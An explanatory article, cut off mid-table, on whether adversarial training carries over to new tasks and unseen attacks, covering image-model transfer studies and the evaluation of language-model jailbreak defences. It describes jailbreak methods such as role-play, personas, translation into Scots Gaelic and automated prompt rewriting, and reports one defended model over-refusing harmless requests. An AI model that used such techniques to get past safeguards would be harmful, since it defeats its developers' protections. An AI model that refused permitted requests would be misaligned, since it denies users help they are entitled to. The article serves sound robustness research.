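# Does adversarial training improve performance on other tasks and against unseen attacks?

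## What adversarial training is and what it might generalise to

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers alter each ordinary training input so that the current model gets it wrong, then train the model on the altered input paired with the correct answer. Inputs changed on purpose to cause an error, without changing the correct answer, are called adversarial examples. In a typical case from *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), an image classifier labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice.

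Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made adversarial training fast enough to be practical in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples without adversarial training and 17.9% with it. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped (the error stayed above 86%), so the benefit came from searching for the changes that do the most damage. Adversarial training also reduced the error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

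That side effect raises the broader question of whether training against one attack makes a model better at anything besides resisting that attack. The question matters in practice because no complete defence exists. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that after a decade of work networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision". Developers can also rarely anticipate every attack or kind of data that a model will encounter in use.

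### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss, the loss being a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the worst possible thing to every input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their training method on this idea. For m training examples the problem is:

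minimise over θ: (1/m) Σᵢ [ maximum over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ is the i-th training input (for an image, a list of pixel values), yᵢ is its correct answer, and L is the loss. The attacker adds δᵢ to xᵢ, where δᵢ is a list of changes of the same length. The double bars measure the size of δᵢ, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest size allowed. When ε = 0, the attacker can't change the input, and the formula reduces to ordinary training.

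The size of a change can be measured in different ways, and the choice affects what an attacker can do. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number in the input, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly. The L2 norm is straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and under it the attacker can either spread the change thinly or concentrate it on a few pixels. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The norm and the budget together define the threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker may make.

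These sets overlap, but neither contains the other. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, once under an L∞ budget of 4/255 and once under an L2 budget of 3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Changing all of them by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 6, twice the L2 budget. An L2 attacker can turn a black pixel white, which an L∞ attacker cannot do.

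Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Training approximates it with projected gradient descent, a short search through the allowed changes. Under an L∞ budget the search goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, its sign shows whether a higher or a lower value would increase the loss.
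3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If any pixel has strayed further than ε from its original value, pull it back to the edge of the budget. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, each round replaces the current input x′ with clip(x′ + α · sign(∇L), x − ε, x + ε). This increases the loss, and the search is called a descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. The training program then takes one ordinary gradient step on θ, using the altered inputs with their correct answers, and runs the search again on the next batch because the weights have changed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds with a step α of 2 and a budget ε of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Each weight update therefore needs about eight gradient computations,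 compared with one in ordinary training.

Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single step, which takes far less compute than a search over many rounds. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network trained on single-step attacks overfits to that narrow set of examples and has no resistance to the longer search. Both attacks add pixel noise within the same budget, so the network fails to generalise even to a very similar attack.

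If the search did find the true maximum and the loss were still low, no change within the budget could fool the model on those inputs. The formula is attractive because this guarantee would cover attack algorithms nobody has invented yet, provided they stay inside the threat model. In practice, researchers estimate robust accuracy, the accuracy when every input is under attack within a stated threat model, by running strong attacks and counting the inputs the model still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this estimate is an upper bound, since a better attack may exist. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against a seven-round search and 45.8% against a twenty-round one.

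About changes outside the threat model, or about other tasks, the formula promises nothing.

### Three questions about generalisation

People who say that adversarial training "generalises" may mean any of three results, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Adversarial training might improve accuracy on another task. To test this, a developer trains a model on a source task, often ImageNet, adapts it to a different target task and measures ordinary accuracy there, without an attacker. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ImageNet classifiers to twelve other sets of labelled images, including aircraft, birds, food, textures and scenes, and also to finding and outlining objects in photographs. Utrera and colleagues used six target sets, including house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, which differ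 a little more from ImageNet. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) covers a range of text tasks. A word cannot change by 1%, so the method there perturbs embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. None of these studies takes a model from pictures to sound or from text to pictures, so a good result is evidence only about other image tasks or other text tasks.

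Accuracy on shifted data means accuracy on the same task when the test data differ from the training data in a way that no attacker chose, such as blur, bad weather, a new camera or a new recording site. This difference is usually called distribution shift.

Robustness to an unseen attack is how well a model withstands an attack from a family that the developers did not use in training. For an image model, the attack might warp the image when the developers trained on pixel noise. For a language model, it might be a role-play prompt when they trained on other kinds of jailbreaks (prompts that get the model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse). Researchers measure this robustness by the model's accuracy under the attack or by how often the attack succeeds.

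The same kind of image change can test either distribution shift or robustness to an unseen attack. If artificial snow is added to test photographs at random, the experiment measures accuracy under distribution shift. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) instead used snow as an attack, with an optimiser setting the intensity of each flake to raise the model's loss. They found that results under unoptimised versions of their attacks tracked results on a standard set of random image corruptions. Once optimised, the attacks produced a pattern of scores across models closer to that of pixel-noise attacks. A model's average performance under difficult conditions is therefore a poor guide to its worst-case performance.

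### Why resistance to one attack need not carry over

We can work this out by hand for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and decides by the score's sign. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and a typical score is about 1. A change of about 1 can then reduce that score to zero.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.01 pushes every input by 0.01 in the harmful direction. Each push moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the 10,000 pushes add up to 1. In general, the score moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.01 × 100. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.01, so a classifier can handle noisy inputs correctly and still misclassify attacked ones.

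An attacker with an L2 budget of 1 can move the score by at most that budget times the L2 norm of the weights. The norm is the square root of 10,000 × 0.0001, which is 1, so the most damaging change again moves the score by 1. For this classifier, the two attackers make the same change to the input.

The damage an L∞ attacker can do grows with the sum of the absolute weights, so training against it favours a classifier that keeps the sum small by relying on a few inputs that are each reliable on their own. In the extreme case, the classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single reliable input and 0 on all the others. The sum drops from 100 to 1, and the L∞ attacker can now move the score by only 0.01, a hundredth of what it could before. But the L2 attacker can still move the score by 1, by putting its whole perturbation of length 1 on that input.

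An L1 attacker does better than before because the training has created a very large weight. An attacker who can change the inputs by a total of 1 does the most damage by putting the whole change on the input with the largest weight.

| Classifier | L∞ change of 0.01 | L2 change of length 1 | L1 change totalling 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 inputs, weight 0.01 each | score moves by 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
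| One reliable input, weight 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed a classification problem with one strong input that matches the right answer, say, 95% of the time and many weak inputs that are each slightly informative. Ordinary training leads a linear classifier to pool the weak inputs, while adversarial training against an L∞ attacker leads it to rely on the strong one. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used the same problem and observed that whether an input is robust depends on the attack. The strong input is robust to small L∞ changes but not to an L1 change, and the reverse is true of the pooled weak inputs.

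The example shows that robustness is not guaranteed to carry over. But neural networks are not linear, and no single pixel determines what a real image shows, so only experiments can show how much robustness carries over in a real network.

### The cost in clean accuracy

A classifier that stops using weakly predictive inputs loses the accuracy they provide. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues analysed, combining these inputs gives more than 99% accuracy without an attack, compared with 95% for the strong input alone. They proved that no classifier for this problem can combine very high ordinary accuracy with robustness.

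Real networks show a similar loss of clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unattacked images. Kaufmann and colleagues, who built the ImageNet-UA benchmark, report that a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized image network, has a clean accuracy of 76.1% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 54.5% after L∞ adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. The adversarial training raises accuracy under an L∞ attack at 4/255 from zero to 38.9%. Smaller training budgets reduce clean accuracy less, to 63.9% at 4/255 and 69.1% at 2/255.

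*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and finds that, despite better methods, the robust models still have substantially lower clean accuracy. Its robust ImageNet models range from 50% to 84% clean accuracy. The improvement Goodfellow and colleagues saw on handwritten digits is therefore unusual. Tsipras and colleagues also found gains in clean accuracy when training data were scarce, most clearly on digits, but the gains shrank as they added data and eventually became losses.

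A loss of this size makes gains elsewhere surprising, because accuracy on one dataset normally predicts accuracy on others well. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on twelve other image-classification datasets. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on these datasets was 0.99 when they froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on its outputs, and 0.96 when they retrained all the weights. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a similarly strong link between accuracy on original and shifted data across many models and kinds of shift, though it was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for a set of tissue images. Either pattern suggests that a network that has lost more than 21 points on ImageNet should do worse almost everywhere. Yet Salman and colleagues report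 that adversarially trained networks often do better on new tasks.

Kornblith and colleagues obtained the correlation of 0.99 from networks they had trained with the same settings, all scoring between 71.6% and 80.8% on ImageNet. Among publicly available networks trained with different settings, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not statistically significant. Some common settings improved ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the frozen features much worse for new tasks. The rule therefore works well for comparing architectures but poorly for comparing training methods, of which adversarial training is one.

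The loss of clean accuracy affects performance against unseen attacks more directly, by limiting it. An attacker who can leave an image unchanged can do at least as well as no attack, so the ResNet-50 that scores 54.5% on clean images cannot score higher under attack, however well its robustness carries over.

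## How transfer is tested

An adversarially trained network can be less accurate on its source task and still be a better starting point for another task, so transfer has to be measured on the target task. The size of any gain depends on how much of the network the experimenters retrain and how many labelled examples they use. For unseen attacks, it depends on which attacks they excluded from training and how strong the test attacks were.

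### Designs for new tasks

Fixed-feature transfer is the simplest design. Researchers freeze a network trained on ImageNet, run images from the target task through it, and train a linear classifier on the outputs of its second-to-last layer (its features). Because the network doesn't change, the classifier's accuracy depends on what the network learned from ImageNet.

Full fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and updates all of them on the target task by gradient descent. A network with poor features can learn better ones this way, so the gap between two source networks tends to narrow. In Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the best robust network's lead fell from 14 points with frozen features to 1 point after full fine-tuning. Anyone claiming that robust networks "transfer better" should therefore say which of the two methods was used.

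Partial fine-tuning lies between fixed-feature transfer, which trains only a new final layer, and full fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network. Utrera and colleagues gave each network a new final layer and trained it together with the last 0, 1, 3 or 9 blocks, each made up of three convolutional layers. The zero-block case is fixed-feature transfer, and nine blocks make up more than half the network. They used adversarial examples only to train the source networks, not during fine-tuning.

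Utrera and colleagues also varied the amount of target data, from 100 images up to 25,600 and then the full training set. An advantage with 100 images may disappear with 25,600, because a network with plenty of examples can learn the features it lacks. Every subset contained at least one image per class, so the smallest subset of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, held exactly one of each. Results from so few images depend heavily on which images are drawn, and they repeated each of the smaller experiments with 20 random seeds. In total, they fine-tuned 14,400 networks, covering four source networks, four fine-tuning depths, six datasets and ten amounts of data, with an average of fifteen seeds for each combination.

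A robust network also has lower ImageNet accuracy than a standard one, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of robustness. To separate the effects, Salman and colleagues trained six architectures at the same robustness level. The more accurate ones transferred better, which suggests that lost accuracy hurts transfer somewhat, even where the benefit of robustness outweighs it.

### Designs for unseen attacks

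Researchers usually test transfer by leaving a family of attacks out of training and then testing on it. In an early version of the ImageNet-UA benchmark, Kang, Sun and colleagues trained 48 networks, each against one of eight attacks, and then tested each network against all eight, including the seven not used in its training. The 2023 version is stricter. Kaufmann and colleagues reserve eight attacks for the final test, forbid their use in building a defence, and provide eleven others for tuning. The separate tuning attacks are needed because adjusting a defence until it does well on the test attacks amounts to training on them.

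A single held-out attack may happen to be easy, so it is better to hold out each attack in turn. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) took the ten most successful of a set of jailbreaks and built ten datasets, each leaving out a different one. It used them to test probes, which are small classifiers fitted to a language model's internal activations. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and the probes often did worse than random guessing. The same design applies directly to adversarial training.

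Another design holds out attacks by date, which is closer to a developer's situation. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They drew many of the jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where users voted on them, sampling the popular ones more often. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The harmless requests are also dated, so the same test can show whether false alarms increase as ordinary use changes. But the jailbreaks are all single messages written by humans, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector, so the 5.5% doesn't indicate how well a determined attacker could do.

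Neither kind of hold-out identifies what produced the robustness. To find that out, experimenters change only the training attacks. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model to rewrite harmful requests until they got past a second model, then trained the second model to refuse the successful rewrites. This reduced attack scores by an average of 43.2%. The same procedure reduced them by only 28.6% when it used prompts from PAIR, an existing attack that revises a prompt after each refusal. Since nothing else changed, the choice of training attacks accounts for the difference.

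The most informative test of transfer may be to train without any attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that selects and rescales some of a language model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. The original version, trained on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts, which contain strings of characters found by automated search, rejected 96.6% of attacks on average. A version trained with the same settings on only the plain requests rejected 96.4%, so in this case the jailbreaks in the training data contributed almost nothing to the average.

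### Scoring robustness to several image attacks

An accuracy of 30% under attack could be excellent or terrible, depending on the attack. Among the attacks in the early ImageNet-UA, the strongest JPEG attack, which alters an image in its compressed form, left even the best network trained against it with 1.1% accuracy. The strongest fog attack left the best fog-trained network with 64.7%. Kang and colleagues corrected for this with a score called UAR (unforeseen attack robustness). For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆:

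UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc is the accuracy of the network under test. ATA (adversarial training accuracy) is the best accuracy at that size among networks trained on attack A. The table gives the published ATA values for an attack that warps the image, next to accuracies for a hypothetical network that never trained on warping.

| Size of warping | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
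|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network trained on warping (%) | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| Invented network (%) | 84 | 80 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 264 |

The invented network's UAR is 100 × 264 / 402.3, or 65.6. Testing only the two smallest sizes would give 97 and suggest that robustness had carried over almost completely, while testing only the three largest would give 26. Kang and colleagues found this pattern in a real network trained on L2 noise, which seemed to resist mild warping but failed under stronger warping.

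A score of 100 is a reference point, not a strict maximum. A larger architecture could in principle exceed it. Networks trained on the test attack usually score a little below 100, because the best trained network may differ from one attack size to the next.

The mUAR is the mean UAR score over six attacks (L1 noise, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and a striped texture known as Gabor noise). An ordinary ResNet-50 has UAR scores of 20.1, 24.9, 1.8, 15.8, 11.9 and 4.9 on these attacks, which gives an mUAR of 13.2. A defence built for one attack can't get a high mUAR unless its robustness carries over to the others.

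The 2023 benchmark has a simpler measure, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), the plain mean of accuracy under the eight reserved attacks, each at one medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a study with human participants to check that attacks of this strength leave the image's content intact. For a ResNet-50 trained on L2 noise the calculation, with the highest accuracy first, is:

(39.7 + 19.4 + 15.4 + 12.2 + 11.9 + 9.7 + 2.5 + 0.3) / 8 = 111.1 / 8 = 13.9

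UA2, the mean accuracy across eight attacks, is a better measure than accuracy under one attack, but a single attack family can still decide a ranking. One model's accuracy of 39.7 under JPEG makes up more than a third of its total across the eight attacks. An L∞-trained ResNet-50 has a lower UA2, 10.0, but with JPEG excluded it would rank slightly ahead of that model, at 10.4 against 10.2. The eight separate figures therefore need to appear beside the mean.

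### Scoring jailbreaks

For language models, the most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce what the attacker wants. Many researchers have counted any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, but the answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They also found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so the answers are often of little use to the attacker.

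Their StrongREJECT score gives credit only for useful help. A language model acting as judge reads the request and the answer, then gives three marks: r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while c (how convincing the answer is) and s (how specific it is) run from 1 to 5. The score is:

(1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

Subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the result between 0 and 1.

| Answer | r | c | s | Score |
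|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 1 | any | any | 0 |
| Agreement followed by nonsense | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Convincing but vague | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Convincing and fully specific | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Scoring the quality of answers instead of counting non-refusals can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A answers 40 of 100 jailbreaks, and each answer rates 2 out of 5 for convincingness and 1 out of 5 for specificity, which gives a StrongREJECT score of 0.125. Model B answers only 10, but each answer gets the maximum score of 1. By non-refusals, A looks four times as vulnerable (40% against 10%). By mean StrongREJECT score, B looks twice as vulnerable (0.10 against 0.05). A mean score can't distinguish many slight failures from a few serious ones, so the refusal rate is still worth reporting with it.

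Souly and colleagues checked StrongREJECT's scores against human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT overestimated harm by 0.01 on average, while a program that searched for refusal phrases overestimated it by 0.48. That agreement with human ratings may not hold for new attacks, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that language-model judges become unreliable when the attack or the attacked model changes. A defence changes how a model writes, so part of the difference between scores before and after the defence could come from the judge. The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers for each combination of attack and model.

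### Threats to validity

When researchers train robust networks at many values of ε and report the best one, that network has an advantage over a single standard network. Salman and colleagues compared twelve robust networks with one standard network as starting points for an object detector on one photograph collection, and three with one on a second. If all thirteen networks in the first comparison were equally good and results varied randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of the twelve would still lead a typical network by about 0.8 points; the actual lead was 1.1. Tuning ε is legitimate, but researchers should choose it using validation images kept apart from the test set, and should make as many attempts with the standard network.

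Adversarial training also often uses more compute than the standard training it is compared with. Utrera and colleagues used source networks trained with a 20-step search, which takes about 21 gradient computations per update, while ordinary training takes one. A fair control gives the standard network the same compute, through longer training, a larger architecture or more data. The difference is large for someone deciding how to train a network. It doesn't matter to someone who downloads a finished one, because, as Utrera and colleagues point out, fine-tuning takes the same compute either way.

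Adversarial training adds variety to the training images, as any noise would. Comparing an adversarially trained network only with a standard one therefore can't show how much of a gain in transfer comes from the attacker's search. A network trained on random noise of the same size provides the necessary control. Utrera and colleagues trained one with an L2 budget of 3 and found that random noise improved transfer, but by less than adversarial noise did. They also found that a network trained on a one-step attack did nearly as well as one trained on the 20-step version.

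Weak attacks make any defence look good. Kang and colleagues trained with 10 search steps for most attacks but tested with 200. To check whether the results had settled, they repeated the tests with 50 steps and found only minor differences. Testers should add steps until accuracy stops falling, and increase the size of the change to the image until the network fails or people can no longer recognise the image. With language models, an attack's strength also depends on whether the attacker can respond to the defence. A fixed list of old prompts doesn't include adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the finished system.

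Running an attack for more steps doesn't help if the gradient is useless. If a defence rounds every pixel before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent then can't use the gradient to find images that fool the network, even though they still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a defence look robust to an attacker who relies on gradients. JPEG compression also involves rounding, so Kaufmann and colleagues had to replace the rounding with a differentiable approximation before they could optimise their JPEG attack. Their 2023 rules give attackers full access to the network and require defenders to let them compute gradients.

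A tester can check for gradient masking by adding attacks that don't use the model's gradients, such as random search or adversarial examples made on another network. An attacker with gradients can do everything an attacker without them can, so if one of these attacks does more damage than the gradient-based attack, something is wrong with the gradient-based one. Accuracy should also fall to zero when the perturbation size is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the image with a different one.

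An attack left out of training may still use the same techniques as the training attacks. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, extracted 16,901 "skills" from 32 papers on jailbreaking, such as passing off a request as academic work, and reduced them to about 397 basic ones. They could reconstruct the skills in attacks published after 15 August 2024 by combining skills from earlier attacks. The *CHASE* attacker had no jailbreak templates to copy, yet it came to use fictional scenes and assumed personas, which also appear in several of the attacks used to test the defence. Robustness to such attacks is useful if future attackers keep recombining old techniques, but it is weak evidence of robustness to a new kind of technique. Testers can address this by measuring how closely each test attack resembles the training attacks and reporting results for the least similar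 ones separately.

A language model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on every measure of jailbreak resistance. An image classifier can't score well this way, because robust accuracy counts only correct answers. Testers can control for this by also sending harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones. Markasserithodi and colleagues report no refusals on 100 ordinary requests, but those came from the same collection as the harmless examples in training. On XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound unsafe, their model complied with only 44.4% of 250 requests, and with 8% of those set in games or fiction. *AttentionSwitch* reports rejected attacks, accepted harmless requests and over-refusals side by side, which makes over-refusal easy to see.

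### A checklist for any claimed gain

1. Is the gain on a new task, on shifted data or against an unseen attack?
2. For a new task, how much of the network did the experimenters retrain, and with how many examples?
3. Did the standard model get the same compute and as many attempts, with the winners chosen on separate data?
4. Is there a version trained on random noise or, for a language model, on plain harmful requests?
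5. How similar are the "unseen" attacks to the training attacks, and did anyone tune the defence on them?
6. Did the testers strengthen the attacks until the results settled, and did they try attacks that need no gradient?
7. Are there separate results for each attack, with human checks on any automated judge?
8. What happened to clean accuracy, or to harmless requests that sound harmful?

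## Experiments on moving robust image models to new tasks

Robust image networks are most useful as starting points when the new task has small, blurry images or few labelled examples. On sharp photographs with thousands of labels, the gain is usually about a percentage point or less, and a network trained with too large a perturbation budget does worse than an ordinary one.

### Twelve target tasks

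Salman and colleagues ran the broadest test, using four architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and variants of ResNet-50 with layers twice and four times as wide. For each architecture, they trained one ordinary network and nine robust ones on ImageNet, with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 for the robust networks. The table gives the best accuracy (%) on each target among the ordinary networks and among the robust ones.

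| Target | Frozen features, ordinary | Frozen features, robust | Full fine-tuning, ordinary | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.69 | 44.14 | 86.57 | 86.24 |
| Birds (Birdsnap) | 48.35 | 50.72 | 75.71 | 76.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.31 | 95.53 | 97.63 | 98.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.14 | 81.08 | 85.99 | 89.04 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 90.12 | 92.76 | 94.75 | 95.62 |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 82.78 | 85.08 | 86.55 | 87.62 |
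| Cars | 44.63 | 50.67 | 91.52 | 91.48 |
| Textures | 70.09 | 70.37 | 75.80 | 76.93 |
| Flowers | 91.90 | 91.84 | 97.04 | 97.21 |
| Food | 65.79 | 69.26 | 88.64 | 89.12 |
| Pets | 91.83 | 92.05 | 94.20 | 94.53 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 55.92 | 58.75 | 63.72 | 64.89 |

With frozen features, robust networks outperform ordinary ones by an average of 5.1 points, or 2.6 without the two CIFAR datasets. With full fine-tuning, the average gain is 0.8 points, and only CIFAR-100 gains more than 1.2. These figures overstate the robust networks' advantage, because each robust result is the best of 36 networks and each ordinary result is the best of four.

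Object detection shows a similarly small effect. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the robust model scored 40.07 and the standard one 39.80, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how completely and accurately a model draws boxes around objects. Repeated runs differed by only about 0.1, so the gain is probably more than noise. But Salman and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 from another public release scored 0.07 points higher than their best robust one.

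In their detailed results, all twelve of the best robust scores with frozen features come from the widest network. Oddly, on most targets, most of that network's gain already appears at a budget of 0.01. At that budget, its accuracy rises from 79.81% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.74% to 43.76% on Aircraft, while ResNet-18 gets slightly worse on both.

A budget of 0.01 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 1%. Rounding an ImageNet-sized image to 256 brightness levels introduces an L2 error of about 0.44, more than forty times as much. Resistance to such a small change is unlikely to explain a ten-point difference. More likely, the ordinary version of the widest network learned unusually poor features for some unrelated reason, although its ImageNet accuracy is almost the same (77.91% against 78.02%). Kornblith and colleagues had already found that some training settings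 can harm features in this way.

ResNet-50 gives a cleaner comparison because its accuracy changes more gradually with the budget. With frozen features, its best robust version is 15 points more accurate than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10, 21 on CIFAR-100, 4.6 on Aircraft and 2.8 on Cars. It leads by about 2 points on Caltech-101 and Textures and by less than 1 on five of the other six targets, and is slightly behind on Flowers.

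The results depend heavily on choosing the budget separately for each target. With a budget of 3 for every target, the robust ResNet-50 does better than the standard one on Aircraft and the two CIFAR sets but worse on the other nine, by 11 points on Birdsnap and 8 on Pets. A single robust network used for every task is therefore likely to do worse than a standard one on most photo datasets.

### Holding robustness fixed

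Salman and colleagues suspected that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help transfer, and that adversarial training increases the first but lowers the second. They compared six architectures at equal robustness, using a perturbation budget of 3 and full fine-tuning. DenseNet-161, which had the highest ImageNet accuracy (66.12%), reached 98.67% on CIFAR-10, while MNASNet, which had the lowest (41.03%), reached 95.99%. Differences in ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variance in CIFAR-10 accuracy among the six robust networks, compared with 79% among their ordinary versions.

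There is weaker evidence that robustness helps when ImageNet accuracy is held fixed. The robust DenseNet-161 has about the same ImageNet accuracy as an ordinary MobileNet-v2 (65.26%) and does better on six of seven target datasets, but it is also a much larger network. Compared with an ordinary DenseNet-161, which is 11 points more accurate on ImageNet, it does better on the two CIFAR datasets and worse on the other five, including Pets (91.85% against 94.55%).

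### Image size

The two CIFAR sets stand out in all these comparisons, probably because their images are small. A CIFAR image is 32 pixels wide, and the experimenters enlarge it to 224 before feeding it to the network, so each original pixel covers 49 pixels. If the enlargement simply copies pixels, the L2 distance between any two images grows by a factor of √49, or 7. A network trained to be insensitive to changes of L2 length 3 will therefore still respond to most of what separates a CIFAR cat from a CIFAR dog, but it may well not respond to the small details that separate two models of aircraft in a sharp photograph.

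Salman and colleagues tested this by shrinking the images in all twelve target sets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them again. The robust networks now performed better on all twelve. The figures below are for ResNet-50 with frozen features, using the best budget for each target.

| Target | Ordinary, original images | Robust, original images | Ordinary, shrunken images | Robust, shrunken images |
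|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 91.07 | 56.55 | 78.86 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 91.26 | 66.65 | 78.31 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.27 | 53.98 | 70.16 |
| Scenes | 54.69 | 54.82 | 23.62 | 33.90 |

The best budget also rose to 1 or more on every target. The robust network's advantage is therefore mostly in handling images that lack detail. This is useful for a low-resolution camera, but both networks were still far more accurate on the original photographs.

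Utrera and colleagues saw the same effect when they fine-tuned the last three blocks of a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101. With the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the robust network scored 83.7% and the ordinary one 79.1%. Salman and colleagues used the original image size, full fine-tuning and the same L2 budget of 3, and their robust ResNet-50 scored lower than the ordinary one, 91.79% against 93.42%.

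### Few labels and unfamiliar images

Utrera and colleagues found that starting from a robust model helped most when they fine-tuned on few target images. The table compares the ordinary network with the one trained at an L2 budget of 3, after retraining the last three blocks. SVHN contains house numbers, and KMNIST contains Japanese characters. Each cell gives the ordinary network's accuracy (%), then the robust network's.

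| Target images used | SVHN | KMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.5 / 37.9 | 34.29 / 51.76 | 48.49 / 51.89 |
| 400 | 37.3 / 61.97 | 52.45 / 71.65 | 66.84 / 71.65 |
| 1,600 | 62.14 / 77.84 | 74.06 / 84.95 | 79.74 / 83.76 |
| 6,400 | 82.63 / 90.46 | 86.7 / 93.61 | 87.28 / 90.91 |
| All | 95.33 / 96.02 | 98.07 / 98.35 | 95.36 / 95.86 |

On SVHN, the robust network did as well with 400 labelled images as the ordinary one did with 1,600, a large saving where labels are expensive. One robust network produced all of these gains, so they don't depend on choosing the best of many perturbation budgets.

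The lead nearly disappears with the full training sets, where each figure comes from a single run, so differences of half a percentage point may be due to chance. With that much data, the developer may not need ImageNet. Utrera and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the full target set, and it beat both transferred networks on SVHN (96.53%) and KMNIST (99.01%), although it had the advantage of training all its layers.

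Utrera and colleagues point out that SVHN and KMNIST, where robustness helped most, are also the targets least like ImageNet. Fine detail learned from ImageNet is no use for classifying images that lack it. But all six of their target sets contain low-resolution images, so the results might be quite different for an unfamiliar target with sharp images, such as medical scans.

### Two disagreements

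A year before these results, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarially robust transfer learning* that using a robust source network lowers accuracy on the target task. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 5/255, froze it and fitted a new final layer for CIFAR. Utrera and colleagues replied that their own network, trained with an L2 budget of 3, transferred better than an ordinary one, which suggests that the choice of norm caused the lower accuracy.

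This can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues also tried L∞ training, with budgets above and below 5/255, and found large gains with the same architecture, the same targets and frozen features.

| Source network | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary | 90.49 | 72.84 |
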